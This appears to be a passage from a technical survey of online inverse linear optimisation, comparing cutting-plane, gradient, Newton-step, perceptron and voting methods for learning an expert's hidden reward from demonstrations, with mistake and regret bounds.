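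The example uses these cuts to turn part of the uncertainty set into a simplex with only one long side. A simplex is the k-dimensional counterpart of a triangle, and its centroid lies 1/(k + 1) of the way from a face to the opposite corner, so a cut may shorten the long side by only that fraction. Shortening it to ε therefore takes on the order of k log(1/ε) mistakes. Another nearly harmless cut then turns the set into a simplex with one more dimension and a new long side. Repeating this for every k up to d − 1 and adding up the mistakes gives the factor of d².

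Lobel and colleagues avoid this by ignoring the set's exact shape in directions where it is already thin. They replace the set with a cylinder that has a box-shaped cross-section in those directions, and cut through the cylinder's centroid. This reduces the number of mistakes to order d log(d/ε).

In the repeated problem, the learner doesn't need the cylinder, because the expert's verdicts let it cut only after a mistake. Giving a verdict in every task burdens the expert, but with the plain centroid rule it reduces the number of mistakes by up to a factor of d.

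### Computing a good centre

Lobel and colleagues cite a 2007 result by Rademacher that computing the centroid exactly is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, so the problem probably has no efficient algorithm. *Saddle-Point Problems with a Low-Dimensional Block Do Not Need Accurate Inner Solves* (2026) notes that exact centroids take little computation for sets with flat faces in up to three dimensions, so a learner with two or three unknowns can use them directly.

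With more unknowns, the learner can estimate the centroid by a random walk inside the uncertainty set. In the hit-and-run method, the learner repeatedly draws a line through its current point in a random direction and moves to a random point on the segment of that line inside the set. It finds the segment's two ends by checking each inequality once. The average of many visited points approximates the centroid.

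The estimate of the centroid doesn't have to be very accurate. *Bandit Convex Optimisation* quotes a theorem by Bertsimas and Vempala about sets rescaled to have variance 1 in every direction. A cut through such a set can miss the centroid by up to 1/(2e), or about 0.18, and still remove at least 18 per cent of the volume. With only 18 per cent guaranteed, the bound in the example rises from 131 to 295. According to *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds*, computing a good enough estimate takes order d⁶ operations per round, up to logarithmic factors, with a small chance that the estimate is bad. For ten unknowns d⁶ is a million, which is manageable, but for a hundred it is a million million.

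Vaidya's method, published in 1989, uses the volumetric centre, which is easier to compute. For each point in the uncertainty set, the distances to the faces determine an ellipsoid around the point that fits inside the set. The volumetric centre is the point where this ellipsoid is largest. After the set changes, one step of Newton's method from the old centre approximates the new one accurately enough.

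The method also limits the number of faces by scoring each one for its influence on the ellipsoid and deleting any whose score falls below a threshold δ. Deleting a face only enlarges the set, and Vaidya places each new cut slightly short of the centre, so neither step can remove the hidden reward or the small cube around it. With this method, the learner makes at most on the order of d log(d/ε) mistakes. According to *An Improved Cutting Plane Method for Convex Optimization* (2020), each update takes about as much computation as multiplying two d × d matrices.

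The constants in this order of growth are very large. *Convex Optimization* tracks progress by the logarithm of the inner ellipsoid's volume. Its proof shows that a new cut lowers this logarithm at the volumetric centre by at least √δ/20, and that deleting a face raises it by at most δ. Even with the best choice of δ, this guarantees net progress of only 1/1,600 per mistake, compared with 0.459 for the centroid. For ten unknowns and ε = 0.01, the bound is roughly 250,000 mistakes. It is lower than the ellipsoid algorithm's bound only when there are more than a thousand unknowns. The proof was written for simplicity, so the method would probably do much better in practice, but the guarantee is of little use for a small problem.

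The bounds for the example compare as follows:

| Point the learner acts on | Mistakes, at most | Work per mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of the enclosing ellipsoid | 1,571 | order d² |
| Centre of the largest inscribed ellipsoid | 310 | a convex optimisation problem |
| Exact centroid | 131 | #P-hard in general |
| Sampled centroid | 295, if every estimate is good enough | order d⁶, up to logarithms |
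| Volumetric centre | about 250,000 | one matrix multiplication, up to a constant |

Later cutting-plane methods need even less computation than Vaidya's. *Function-free Optimization via Comparison Oracles* (2026) summarises two of them, both of which need of order d log(d/ε) cuts for this problem. The first, from *A Faster Cutting Plane Method* (2015), takes about d³ operations in total, up to logarithmic factors. The second, from *An Improved Cutting Plane Method*, takes about d² operations per cut, the same order as the ellipsoid method. For very large d, the ellipsoid method therefore no longer has an advantage in computing time, though its update is still a short formula and far easier to program.

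When a person gives the demonstrations and there are only a few dozen unknowns, extra mistakes are usually worse than extra computation, so the sampled centroid or the inscribed ellipsoid is the better choice. *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (2024), which teaches robots safety constraints through human corrections, uses the inscribed ellipsoid rather than the centroid because it is faster to compute and still guarantees that the volume shrinks. The centre of the largest inscribed ball is another option, but it lacks this guarantee.

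The ellipsoid method still makes sense when demonstrations take almost no effort, for example when the expert is a program, or when the learner has too little memory to store its past cuts. With a thousand unknowns and ε = 0.01, its bound is about 19 million mistakes, a number only a program could correct.

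## Counting total loss instead of mistakes

A mistake bound leaves out every loss below the tolerance. With ten unknowns, ε = 0.01 and a million tasks without task rewards, a learner that acts on the exact centroid makes at most 131 mistakes. Each mistake loses at most 2, so their total loss is at most 262. But the learner may lose just under 0.01 on every other task without the expert objecting, which adds up to almost 10,000. In general, these small losses can add up to εT, where T is the number of tasks, or horizon.

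Lowering the tolerance ε to 1/T raises the mistake bound only to 331, because ε appears inside a logarithm, and keeps the total loss to at most 663. But the expert would have to notice a loss as small as one millionth.

Most later work drops the verdict instead. In each task the learner sees the menu and picks an action, and the expert then shows what it would have picked, whether or not the learner did well. The learner never finds out how much it lost. Its regret is the total loss,

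$$\mathrm{Reg}_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\theta_*+R_t)^{\top}(x_t^{*}-x_t),$$

where x_t is the feature vector of the learner's action and x_t* that of the expert's. The papers in this section have no task reward, so for them R_t is zero. They call the problem online inverse linear optimisation or, following Gollapudi and colleagues, contextual recommendation.

How much work this requires from the expert depends on the application. A navigation service gets its demonstrations without extra work from drivers, because they take some route anyway. A senior doctor who reviews a junior's treatment decisions has to say what the right treatment would have been in every case.

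A regret bound also limits the number of mistakes, but only weakly. A regret of 100 allows nearly 10,000 mistakes with a loss of just over 0.01 each.

### The cutting-plane game

Gollapudi and colleagues reduce the problem to a game about a hidden point. In each round the learner names a point p_t. An adversary answers with a direction v_t of length 1 in which the hidden point θ* lies at least as far out as p_t. The learner pays the distance between the two in that direction,

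$$r_t=(\theta_*-p_t)^{\top}v_t\ \ge 0.$$

To use a strategy for this game in the original problem, the learner treats p_t as its estimate of the hidden reward and plays the best action under p_t + R_t. Let δ_t be the expert's feature vector minus the learner's. If δ_t is zero, the learner has no loss on the task and skips the round. Otherwise it gives the strategy the direction of δ_t as the adversary's answer. As in the proof of the mistake bound, the task reward cancels, so (θ* − p_t)ᵀδ_t equals the learner's loss plus the amount by which the learner's action scores higher than the expert's under p_t + R_t. Neither term can be negative, so the answer is legal and the loss is at most (θ* − p_t)ᵀδ_t, which is r_t times the length of δ_t. When all actions lie in the unit ball, that length is at most 2, so the regret is at most twice the sum of the r_t, regardless of the size of the task rewards.

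The second task used to illustrate the ellipsoid method shows how the two losses differ. The hidden reward θ* was (0.2, 0.8), the estimate p was (−1/3, 1/3) and δ was (0.5, 0.5). The learner lost 0.3, but (θ* − p)ᵀδ is 0.5. The extra 0.2 is the amount by which the estimate wrongly favoured the learner's action.

A learner that plays the game this way is proper, meaning it fixes an estimate before it sees the menu and then picks the best action under that estimate. The adversary can design the menu based on this estimate, so v_t may depend on p_t.

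### Why one good cut is not enough

The learner could try an ordinary cutting-plane method in this game, but as Gollapudi and colleagues point out, such methods only guarantee that some cut will pass close to the hidden point. The ellipsoid method, for example, needs at most on the order of d² log(1/δ) queries to find a cut that passes within δ of the point, but later cuts may be far away again. This does no harm in optimisation, where one can evaluate the function at every query and keep the best point. In the repeated problem, every query is also an action, so its loss counts towards the total.

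Suppose there are two unknowns and the first twenty tasks all test the first coordinate. Each task halves the region of possible rewards, which starts as a square. What remains is a strip 2 units long and about two millionths wide. It has the same area as a square with sides of 0.002, and the last cut passed within two millionths of the hidden reward. Yet the learner can still lose 1 on the first task that tests the second coordinate.

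If the learner isn't told whether each choice was a mistake, it also cuts the uncertainty set after choices that weren't mistakes. Those cuts may remove part of the small cube used to prove the mistake bound, so the set's volume no longer has a lower limit.

### A loss that no learner can avoid

Sakaue and colleagues proved a lower bound using tasks that each test a different coordinate. In Gupta and colleagues' version for the unit ball, every coordinate of the hidden reward is 1/√d or −1/√d, with signs drawn at random. Task i offers two actions, e_i and −e_i, where e_i has a 1 in coordinate i and zeros elsewhere.

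Earlier tasks give no information about the sign of coordinate i, so any learner picks the wrong action with probability 1/2. A wrong choice adds 2/√d to the loss, so the expected loss is 1/√d per task and √d after d tasks. Later tasks can't reduce the total, because no loss is negative. For some choice of signs, the learner's expected regret is therefore at least √d. If the learner doesn't randomise, the adversary can make every choice wrong and force a regret of 2√d.

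The conversion described earlier also extends the bound to decision processes, with hidden rewards of 1 or −1 and the zero vector replacing −e_i. Each wrong choice then adds 1 to the regret, so the expected regret is at least d/2, or 50 for a process with 101 states.

Cai and colleagues show that √d remains a lower bound for the cutting-plane game even if the learner finds out its loss r_t after each round, and that a simple rule then achieves it exactly. The learner works out θ*ᵀv_t from r_t and always queries the shortest vector that agrees with all the values it has worked out. It incurs a loss only when the round's direction has a component outside the span of the earlier ones, which happens at most d times. Each such round removes at least r_t² from the squared length of the part of θ* the learner has not yet found. There are therefore at most d nonzero losses, and their squares add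 up to at most 1, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the losses add up to at most √d.

### Gradient descent

The simplest method corrects the estimate by a small step after every disagreement. Bärmann, Martin and colleagues (2018), in *An Online-Learning Approach to Inverse Optimization*, the full version of a 2017 conference paper, start from a measure of how badly an estimate c explains the expert's choice,

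$$\ell_t(c)=\max_{x\in X_t}c^{\top}x-c^{\top}x_t^{*},$$

where X_t is the menu. This is the amount by which the expert's action falls short of the best action under c. It is convex in c and zero at the hidden reward, and −δ_t is a subgradient at the learner's estimate (the counterpart of a slope for functions with kinks). Gradient descent therefore adds ηδ_t to the estimate, where η is the step size, and moves the result back to the nearest point of the unit ball if it has left it.

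The regret bound follows from the distance to the hidden reward. Moving back into the ball can't increase this distance, so

$$\|p_{t+1}-\theta_*\|^2\le\|p_t-\theta_*\|^2-2\eta(\theta_*-p_t)^{\top}\delta_t+\eta^2\|\delta_t\|^2.$$

The middle term is at least 2η times the loss in task t, and the last is at most 4η². Starting from p₁ = 0 and adding up over all tasks gives

$$\mathrm{Reg}_T\le\frac{1}{2\eta}+2\eta T,$$

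which is 2√T for η = 1/(2√T). The bound doesn't depend on the number of unknowns. An average loss of 0.01 takes 40,000 tasks.

Each update takes on the order of d operations, not counting planning. Earlier work on inverse optimisation mostly relied on duality, which requires convex sets of options. Bärmann and colleagues' method needs only a planning routine and can also handle yes-or-no decisions.

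For arbitrary sequences of linear losses, no method can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than √T. The faster methods avoid this limit by using the fact that the expert's choices all come from a single hidden reward, so (θ* − p_t)ᵀδ_t is never negative.

### The circumcentre rule

Without a task reward, only the direction of the hidden reward affects the expert's choices. Besbes, Fonseca and Lobel (2021), in *Contextual Inverse Optimization*, therefore describe the uncertainty set as a cone of directions. Its circumcentre is the direction whose largest angle to any direction in the set is as small as possible. Suppose this angle is α, below 90 degrees, and the options on the menu are at most 1 apart. Then acting as if the circumcentre were the true direction loses at most sin α in the next task. For any such α, there are uncertainty sets for which no rule can guarantee a smaller loss.

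However, using this rule in every task can lead to regret proportional to T. The circumcentre can lie on the edge of the uncertainty set, just as the centre of the smallest circle around a half-disc lies on its straight side. The adversary then offers two actions that are almost equally good under the circumcentre. The learner picks the wrong one and loses a substantial amount, but the cut runs along the edge and removes almost none of the set. The adversary can repeat this indefinitely with slightly different menus.

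Besbes and colleagues fix this by replacing the uncertainty set with an ellipsoidal cone that contains it. The cone's axis is always well inside it, so a large loss now produces a useful cut. They update the cone much as the ellipsoid method updates an ellipsoid, but skip the update when the decision was nearly optimal, because those cuts would make the cone too thin.

If the initial uncertainty set fits in a cone with an angle below 90 degrees, the regret is of order d² ln T. Otherwise the learner starts in a smaller subspace where this condition holds and gradually adds dimensions, which raises the bound to d⁴ ln T. The threshold for skipping a task has to shrink as T grows so that the losses on skipped tasks don't add up. The number of updates rises with the logarithm of the threshold's inverse, which produces the ln T factor. In simulations of a consumer choosing products on a budget,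 both versions had lower regret than the methods of Bärmann and colleagues in every instance tested.

### The centroid of an enlarged set

Gollapudi and colleagues keep the exact uncertainty set K_t but query the centroid of a slightly larger set, which contains every point within 1/T of K_t. The volume of this larger set is always at least that of a ball of radius 1/T, however close the cuts come to the hidden reward. This restores the lower limit on volume that was missing without verdicts.

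The proof distinguishes tasks by the width of K_t in the direction of the cut:

- If the width is below 50d/T, the learner pays less than 50d/T in the game. Over T rounds this comes to at most 50d.
- If the width is at least 50d/T, the cut leaves at most 90 per cent of the enlarged volume. This follows from a version of Grünbaum's theorem for cuts that narrowly miss the centroid. The enlarged version of the remaining half extends past the cut by 1/T, but that matters little when K_t is so much wider.

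The enlarged set starts as a ball of radius 1 + 1/T, so its volume can shrink by a factor of at most (T + 1)ᵈ. There are therefore at most about 9.5d ln(T + 1) rounds with a wide cut, and each costs at most 2. Doubling the total to get back to the original problem gives

$$\mathrm{Reg}_T\le 100d+38\,d\ln(T+1).$$

The logarithm comes from setting the radius to 1/T. A fixed radius would remove the logarithm from the count of wide cuts, but the losses from narrow cuts could then add up to a multiple of T.

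For ten unknowns, this bound is lower than gradient descent's 2√T only after about 13 million tasks, and by then the computation is infeasible. The uncertainty set may have a face for every past task, and Sakaue and colleagues estimate that approximating its centroid accurately enough takes at least on the order of d⁵T³ operations per task. With ten unknowns and a thousand tasks, that is already on the order of 10¹⁴ operations per task.

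### The online Newton step

Gradient descent takes equally long steps in new directions and in directions that the expert's choices have tested many times. The online Newton step keeps a matrix A, adds a multiple of δ_tδ_tᵀ to it after each task, and moves the estimate along A⁻¹δ_t instead of δ_t. Its steps become short in the directions tested often and stay long in the others.

The method has logarithmic regret for losses with enough curvature, but the losses here are linear. Sakaue and colleagues solve this by adding a quadratic term. Writing z = (θ − p_t)ᵀδ_t for a candidate reward θ, they use the loss

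$$f_t(\theta)=-\eta z+\eta^2z^2.$$

It is zero at the learner's estimate. At the hidden reward, z lies between 0 and some bound B, so z² ≤ Bz. With η = 1/(5B), the quadratic term is at most a fifth of the linear one, so ηz − η²z² is at least four fifths of ηz. The standard guarantee for the online Newton step limits the sum of ηz − η²z² over all tasks to order d ln T. The sum of z is therefore also at most order d ln T, and so is the regret, which is no larger than that sum.

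The logarithm comes from the growth of A. If there is one unknown and every task tests it equally, A grows in proportion to t, and the amount task t contributes to the bound shrinks like 1/t. Over T tasks, these contributions add up to about ln T, and with d unknowns there are d such sums.

Updating the inverse of A takes on the order of d² operations, regardless of the number of earlier tasks. The learner also has to project the estimate back onto the set of possible rewards, using A to measure distance. For the unit ball, this projection takes on the order of d³ operations with standard methods, so it usually accounts for most of the update's computation.

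### The second-order perceptron

*Simple Projection-Free Algorithm for Contextual Recommendation with Logarithmic Regret and Robustness* (Sakaue, 2026) removes the projection. When there is no task reward, doubling the estimate doesn't change which action is best under it, so the estimate doesn't need to stay in the ball.

A version without the matrix A shows how this works. Let the estimate be S, the sum of all past δ's. The learner's action is best under S, so Sᵀδ_t ≤ 0 for the new δ_t. Adding δ_t therefore increases the squared length of S by at most ‖δ_t‖² ≤ 4, so S has length at most 2√T after T tasks. The regret, θ*ᵀS, is also at most 2√T.

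Sakaue's algorithm uses A⁻¹S as the estimate, where A is λ times the identity matrix plus the sum of all past δδᵀ. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality now gives

$$\mathrm{Reg}_T=\theta_*^{\top}S\le\sqrt{\theta_*^{\top}A\,\theta_*}\;\sqrt{S^{\top}A^{-1}S}.$$

The quantity under the second root is at most H, the logarithm of the determinant of A/λ. This is where ln T enters, since H can be as large as d ln(1 + 4T/(λd)). The quantity under the first root is λ‖θ*‖² plus the sum of the squared losses. No loss exceeds 2, so that sum is at most twice the regret. Hence Reg² ≤ (λ + 2Reg)H, and solving for the regret gives

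$$\mathrm{Reg}_T\le 2H+\sqrt{\lambda H}.$$

Each update takes on the order of d² operations. In Sakaue's experiments, the algorithm ran faster than the online Newton step and had lower regret.

The argument that only the direction of p matters fails when there is a known task reward R, because p + R and 2p + R can favour different actions. The circumcentre rule has the same problem. One remedy is to append the value of the task reward, Rᵀx, to every feature vector x as an extra coordinate whose true weight is 1. The learner treats this weight as unknown, so again only the direction of the hidden vector, now one coordinate longer, matters. This adds one unknown and makes the bound depend on the size of the task rewards. The learner may also set the weight too low at first, and so give too little importance to a goal that the designer stated explicitly.

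The table compares the methods without task rewards. The last column gives the bound for ten unknowns and a million tasks. A dash means that the published result gives only the order of growth. For the perceptron, λ is 40, the value used in Sakaue's analysis for this case.

| Method | Growth of regret | Work per task, besides planning | Bound on regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | √T | order d | 2,000 |
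| Circumcentre of an ellipsoidal cone | d⁴ ln T | polynomial in d and T | – |
| Centroid of the enlarged set | d ln T | order d⁵T³ or more | 6,245 |
| Online Newton step | d ln T | order d², plus a projection | – |
| Second-order perceptron | d ln T | order d² | 245 |

The perceptron is not always the best choice. With 100 unknowns and 10,000 tasks, its bound is 305, while gradient descent's is 200. With ten unknowns, the lower bound √d is only 3.2, and the methods with bounded regret get much closer to it by making A grow faster.

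## Algorithms whose total loss stays bounded

A regret bound of order d ln T grows without limit as the number of tasks T increases. With ten unknowns, the second-order perceptron's bound is 245 after a million tasks and 557 after a trillion. A bound that is uniform in T does not depend on T, so it limits the total loss even over an endless sequence. Like a mistake bound, it does not determine when the loss will occur.

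The lower bound from the last section implies that no upper bound on the total loss can grow more slowly than √d when the hidden reward and the actions lie in the unit ball. The first upper bound, from 2021, was exponential in d. Since October 2026, the best upper bound has been of order √d.

### The first bound without T

Gollapudi and colleagues act on the centre of the John ellipsoid, the largest ellipsoid inside the uncertainty set. Their centroid method enlarges the set by 1/T, which adds the logarithm to its loss bound. With the John ellipsoid, they instead enlarge the set by a different radius r in each task, proportional to the set's width in the direction of the cut. Only the proof uses r, so the learner doesn't have to choose it.

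If r is at most the width divided by 100dᵈ⁺¹, the cut removes at least a fraction 1/(20dᵈ) of the enlarged set's volume. That volume never falls below the volume of a ball of radius r, so each value of r can occur in at most 20dᵈ⁺¹ ln(2/r) tasks. The loss on each of these tasks is at most the width, or about 200dᵈ⁺¹r. Halving r halves this bound but adds only a constant to the logarithm, so the total loss over r = 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on is finite, of order d²⁽ᵈ⁺¹⁾, or exp(O(d log d)).

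For d = 10 unknowns, the bound d²⁽ᵈ⁺¹⁾ is 10²². It is so large because the uncertainty set can be up to d times as wide as the ellipsoid in every direction, so a cut through the ellipsoid's centre may remove only about d⁻ᵈ of the set. The algorithm may do much better than this bound. Gollapudi and colleagues had no lower bound for it and left open whether this rule or the plain centroid rule has regret polynomial in d.

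### Menus with special structure

Restricting the menus makes bounded regret much easier to achieve. Sakaue, Bao and Tsuchiya assumed in 2025 that every action earns less reward than the best action by at least Δ times the distance between the two. According to *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, this gives regret of order 1/Δ².

In the unit ball, the last section's perceptron without the matrix A does even better under this condition. Its regret is at most the length of its estimate S, and ‖S‖² is at most the sum of ‖δ_t‖², where δ_t is the expert's action minus the learner's. Since no δ_t is longer than 2,

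$$\mathrm{Reg}_T^2\le\sum_t\|\delta_t\|^2\le 2\sum_t\|\delta_t\|\le\frac{2}{\Delta}\,\mathrm{Reg}_T,$$

so the regret is at most 2/Δ. In the tasks behind the √d lower bound, Δ is 1/√d, and 2/Δ is exactly the 2√d that they force a deterministic learner to lose. The weakness is that a long sequence of tasks is likely to include two nearly tied actions at some point. Δ is then close to zero and the bound is useless, even though choosing wrongly between those two actions costs almost nothing.

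*Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds* instead assumes that the menus are M-convex. Actions are vectors of whole numbers, and the condition applies to any two actions x and y on a menu. If x has more of item i than y does, then y must have more of some item j such that x can swap one unit of i for one of j, y can do the reverse, and both results are on the menu. For example, the menu of all ways to choose three dishes out of ten is M-convex, and so is the menu of all spanning trees in a network.

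On an M-convex menu, an action is optimal exactly when no single exchange improves it, so only the order of the hidden reward's coordinates matters. A diner who picks dishes 1, 2 and 3 out of ten reveals that each of them is worth at least as much as each of the other seven. The learner records such comparisons and acts on a reward that agrees with all of them. Whenever its choice differs from the expert's, it learns at least one new comparison. Ten unknown values form 45 pairs, so the learner chooses wrongly at most 45 times.

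Acting on the centroid of the rewards that agree with the comparisons lowers this limit on wrong choices to 32. Each wrong choice leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/e of the remaining volume, but the rewards whose coordinates are in the same order as the hidden reward's are never ruled out, and they make up 1/10! of the starting volume. With 100 unknowns, the centroid method lowers the limit from 4,950 to 793. These limits count every wrong choice, however small the loss. The argument fails if task rewards vary, because the order of the coordinates can then change from one task to the next.

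*Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping* (Kitaoka, 2026) allows any menu of vectors with bounded integer entries, as long as the expert's best action is always unique. Because the entries are bounded integers, the difference between two actions can take only finitely many values. Kitaoka shows that under some reward, not necessarily the hidden one, the expert's choice scores higher than every alternative the learner might pick by at least a fixed margin γ.

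This is enough to bound the number of wrong choices made by the online Newton step, which changes its estimate only after a wrong choice. After K wrong choices, its guarantee bounds the sum of (θ − p_t)ᵀδ_t by order d ln K, where θ is the separating reward and p_t the estimate. Each wrong choice adds at least γ to this sum, so the sum is at least γK. Since γK eventually outgrows d ln K, K is finite.

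But the margin γ can be tiny. For ten yes-or-no features and a hidden reward in the unit ball, Kitaoka guarantees only that γ is at least about one sixteen-millionth. With that value, the bound on wrong choices is about 39 billion. The regret bound is about 2,400 because it depends on γ only through a logarithm.

### A vote across all accuracies

In August 2026, Dewasurendra gave the first bound for arbitrary menus that is polynomial in d. The method also treats losses of different sizes separately, but it replaces the uncertainty set with a weighted vote.

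Losses are scaled so that none exceeds 1. For each accuracy 2⁻ʲ, where j = 1, 2, 3, …, the learner makes a finite list of candidate rewards. Whatever the hidden reward is, the list contains a candidate whose losses are all within 2⁻ʲ/2 of the losses under the hidden reward. Each candidate defines a test, and an action passes if its loss under that candidate is at most 2⁻ʲ/2. The tests for accuracy 2⁻ʲ start with equal weights that sum to 2⁻ʲ.

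In each task, the learner plays the action that passes tests with the greatest total weight. After the demonstration, it deletes every test that the expert's action fails and doubles the weight of every test that the expert's action passes but the learner's fails.

The total weight of the tests never increases. The tests that the learner's action passed weigh at least as much in total as those that the expert's action passed. The update deletes the tests that only the learner's action passed and doubles the weight of those that only the expert's action passed, so it removes at least as much weight as it adds.

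Now take the candidate closest to the hidden reward at accuracy 2⁻ʲ. The expert's action always passes its test, so the learner never deletes it. The learner's action fails it whenever the loss exceeds 2⁻ʲ, and the test's weight then doubles. If there are N_j tests at this accuracy, the weight starts at 2⁻ʲ/N_j and can never exceed 1, so

$$\#\{t:\text{loss}_t>2^{-j}\}\le j+\log_2 N_j.$$

With d unknowns, log₂ N_j is of order dj. As j increases, the number of losses above 2⁻ʲ grows in proportion to j while 2⁻ʲ halves, so the total loss converges. For finite menus in the unit ball, the regret is at most 9.17d + 4. Voting at a single accuracy would not limit losses smaller than that accuracy, and choosing the accuracy to suit the horizon would make the bound grow as d ln T again.

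For ten unknowns and a thousand tasks, the proof's estimate is about 10³⁸ tests for the finest accuracy alone. The vote is practical only when the hidden reward has a single free parameter, such as a direction in a plane. Dewasurendra tried this case on ten users of the film-rating site MovieLens, with films reduced to two features and a version of the vote that tolerates imperfect choices. This version needed 4,810 tests per user. Over 256 menus of ten films, its total loss averaged 3.5, compared with 7.7 for a learner that kept a single estimate.

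The vote is also improper, meaning that its winning action need not be the best under any single reward. The learner therefore gets good actions without an estimate of the expert's reward.

### A metric that grows faster

Cai and colleagues obtained order d with a proper learner and only about d² operations per task, besides planning. They return to the cutting-plane game, in which the learner names an estimate p_t, receives a direction v_t of length 1 and pays r_t = (θ* − p_t)ᵀv_t. Like the online Newton step, their learner keeps a matrix A that records how thoroughly past tasks have covered each direction. It starts with p₁ = 0 and A₁ = I and then updates

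$$s_t=\sqrt{v_t^{\top}A_t^{-1}v_t},\qquad A_{t+1}=A_t+\frac{\tau}{s_t}v_tv_t^{\top},\qquad p_{t+1}=p_t+\alpha A_{t+1}^{-1}v_t.$$

The value of s_t is 1 in a new direction and shrinks as A grows. Dividing by s_t therefore makes A grow faster in directions the learner has already covered well.

Their example with one unknown shows why this removes the logarithm. A is then a single number a, and s_t² is 1/a. Adding τ in every round makes a grow like τt, so the s_t² shrink like 1/t and add up to about (ln T)/τ. The new update adds τ√a instead, so √a grows in proportion to t. The s_t² then shrink like 1/t², and their sum stays below about 2/τ however large T is.

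To bound the regret, Cai and colleagues follow the squared distance between the estimate and the hidden reward, measured with the current matrix:

$$D_t^2=(\theta_*-p_t)^{\top}A_t(\theta_*-p_t).$$

One round changes it by at most

$$-2\alpha r_t+\frac{\tau}{s_t}r_t^2+\alpha^2s_t^2.$$

The first term is the progress made by the step, and the last is the cost of the step's length. The middle term is a penalty for enlarging A, because the same gap now counts for more. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, r_t is at most D_t s_t, so the penalty is at most τD_t r_t. As long as τD_t ≤ α, it uses up no more than half of the progress. Adding up all rounds gives

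$$\alpha\sum_t r_t\le 1+\alpha^2\sum_t s_t^2.$$

The sum of the s_t² is bounded in any number of dimensions. The trace of A^(−1/2) starts at d, is never negative, and falls by at least τs_t²/4 each round, so the s_t² add up to at most 4d/τ. Earlier proofs used log det A, which can grow without bound.

Setting τ = 1/(6d) and α = 1/(2√3d) makes the last term above at most 2. This also keeps D_t small enough that τD_t ≤ α. The r_t then add up to at most 6√3d. Doubling this to return to the original problem gives a regret of at most 12√3d, or about 20.8d.

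Cai and colleagues also cover menus whose actions differ in only k directions, however many features they have. The learner guesses k, and when the number of directions it has seen reaches its guess, it doubles the guess and restarts. Its regret is at most 84k.

The condition τD_t ≤ α also prevents the proof from giving a √d bound. D_t can be 1 at the start, so α must be at least τ. The bound on the step costs, 4dα/τ, is then at least 4d for any choice of constants.

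### The right order, but no usable algorithm

Sakaue (2026), in *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights*, reached a bound of order √d by replacing the list of candidate rewards over which the vote is taken. Such a list has to cover a d-dimensional ball, which takes a number of candidates exponential in d even at low accuracy. This alone contributes order d to Dewasurendra's bound.

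Sakaue replaces the candidates with matrices acting on polynomials in d variables. For each accuracy 2⁻ᵏ, any two actions determine such a matrix, and the hidden reward determines a unit vector. Together they give a number whose sign shows which action is better. The polynomials need a degree of only around 4ᵏ, so rougher comparisons need lower degrees. Each accuracy adds a term to the regret bound proportional to 2⁻ᵏ times the logarithm of the number of independent polynomials. This term is about √d when 4ᵏ is close to d and shrinks geometrically on either side, so the sum is also of order √d.

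The learner keeps a score matrix for each accuracy level and uses these matrices to compare every pair of actions on the menu. It then solves a linear program to find a probability distribution over the actions that no single action beats on average under these scores. It draws its action from this distribution.

The expected regret is at most 2²¹√d, or 6.6 million for ten unknowns. This bound is lower than 20.8d only for more than ten billion unknowns. Sakaue did not try to reduce the constant, and the result matters because it shows that √d is the right order. The method needs up to (dT)^O(d) calls to the planning routine per task, and Sakaue proved no polynomial limit on the remaining computation. Sakaue ends the paper by asking whether a polynomial-time learner could achieve the same order.

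### Revoking part of the metric

Gupta and colleagues answered yes in October 2026. They call each addition to A a stretch, and their learner uses temporary stretches with larger weights than those of Cai and colleagues. The stretch from task t has weight γ_t = 1/(8s_t²) instead of 1/(6ds_t).

If such heavy stretches were permanent, the estimate could stall. Suppose the hidden reward is (1, 0, …, 0) and every direction v_t the learner receives is that same vector. Each stretch multiplies the entry of A in this direction by 9/8, so each step is 8/9 as long as the last. With a first step of α = 1/(3√d), all the steps together cover at most 9α, or 3/√d. For 100 unknowns this is 0.3, so the estimate never gets closer to the hidden reward than 0.7, and the learner loses at least 0.7 in every round.

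Gupta and colleagues therefore give each stretch a slab, which contains the points p with

$$|(p-p_{t+1})^{\top}v_t|<4\alpha s_t^2,$$

where p_{t+1} is the estimate at which the learner made the stretch. The slab does not rule out any rewards, and the hidden reward may lie outside it. It only determines how long the stretch lasts. Each round works as follows:

1. The learner receives v_t and starts moving its estimate with velocity A⁻¹v_t. It continues for a time α = 1/(3√d).
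2. If the estimate reaches the edge of an earlier stretch's slab, the learner revokes that stretch by subtracting it from A. The estimate continues from there with the new velocity.
3. When the time is up, the learner computes s_t from the current A and adds the new stretch γ_t v_t v_tᵀ, with its slab centred on the new estimate.

In the stalling example with 100 unknowns, the first revocation happens in round 7. After that, the estimate moves toward the hidden reward by about half of α per round. It reaches the hidden reward after about 60 rounds, and the r_t add up to roughly 30.

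### Why the refund cancels the penalty

The proof again tracks the squared distance D². The move in round t lowers D² by at least 2αr_t − α²s_t². The stretch then adds γ_t times the square of the remaining gap along v_t. Revoking the stretch subtracts γ_t times the square of the gap at that moment.

Let ξ_t be the distance that the estimate moves along v_t during round t, and Δ_t the distance that it moves along v_t between the making and the revoking of the stretch. The gap is r_t − ξ_t when the learner makes the stretch and r_t − ξ_t − Δ_t when it revokes it. The penalty minus the refund is therefore

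$$\gamma_t\big[(r_t-\xi_t)^2-(r_t-\xi_t-\Delta_t)^2\big]=2\gamma_t\Delta_t r_t-\gamma_t\Delta_t(\Delta_t+2\xi_t).$$

The terms in r_t² have cancelled. They were what forced Cai and colleagues to use light stretches.

At the edge of the slab, Δ_t is 4αs_t² or −4αs_t². Since γ_t is 1/(8s_t²), the term 2γ_tΔ_t r_t is at most αr_t, which is half of the progress from the move. And since ξ_t lies between 0 and αs_t², the amount subtracted is at least

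$$\frac{1}{8s_t^2}\cdot4\alpha s_t^2\cdot(4\alpha s_t^2-2\alpha s_t^2)=\alpha^2s_t^2,$$

which covers the cost of the move exactly. Over its lifetime, a revoked stretch and the move before it therefore lower D² by at least αr_t.

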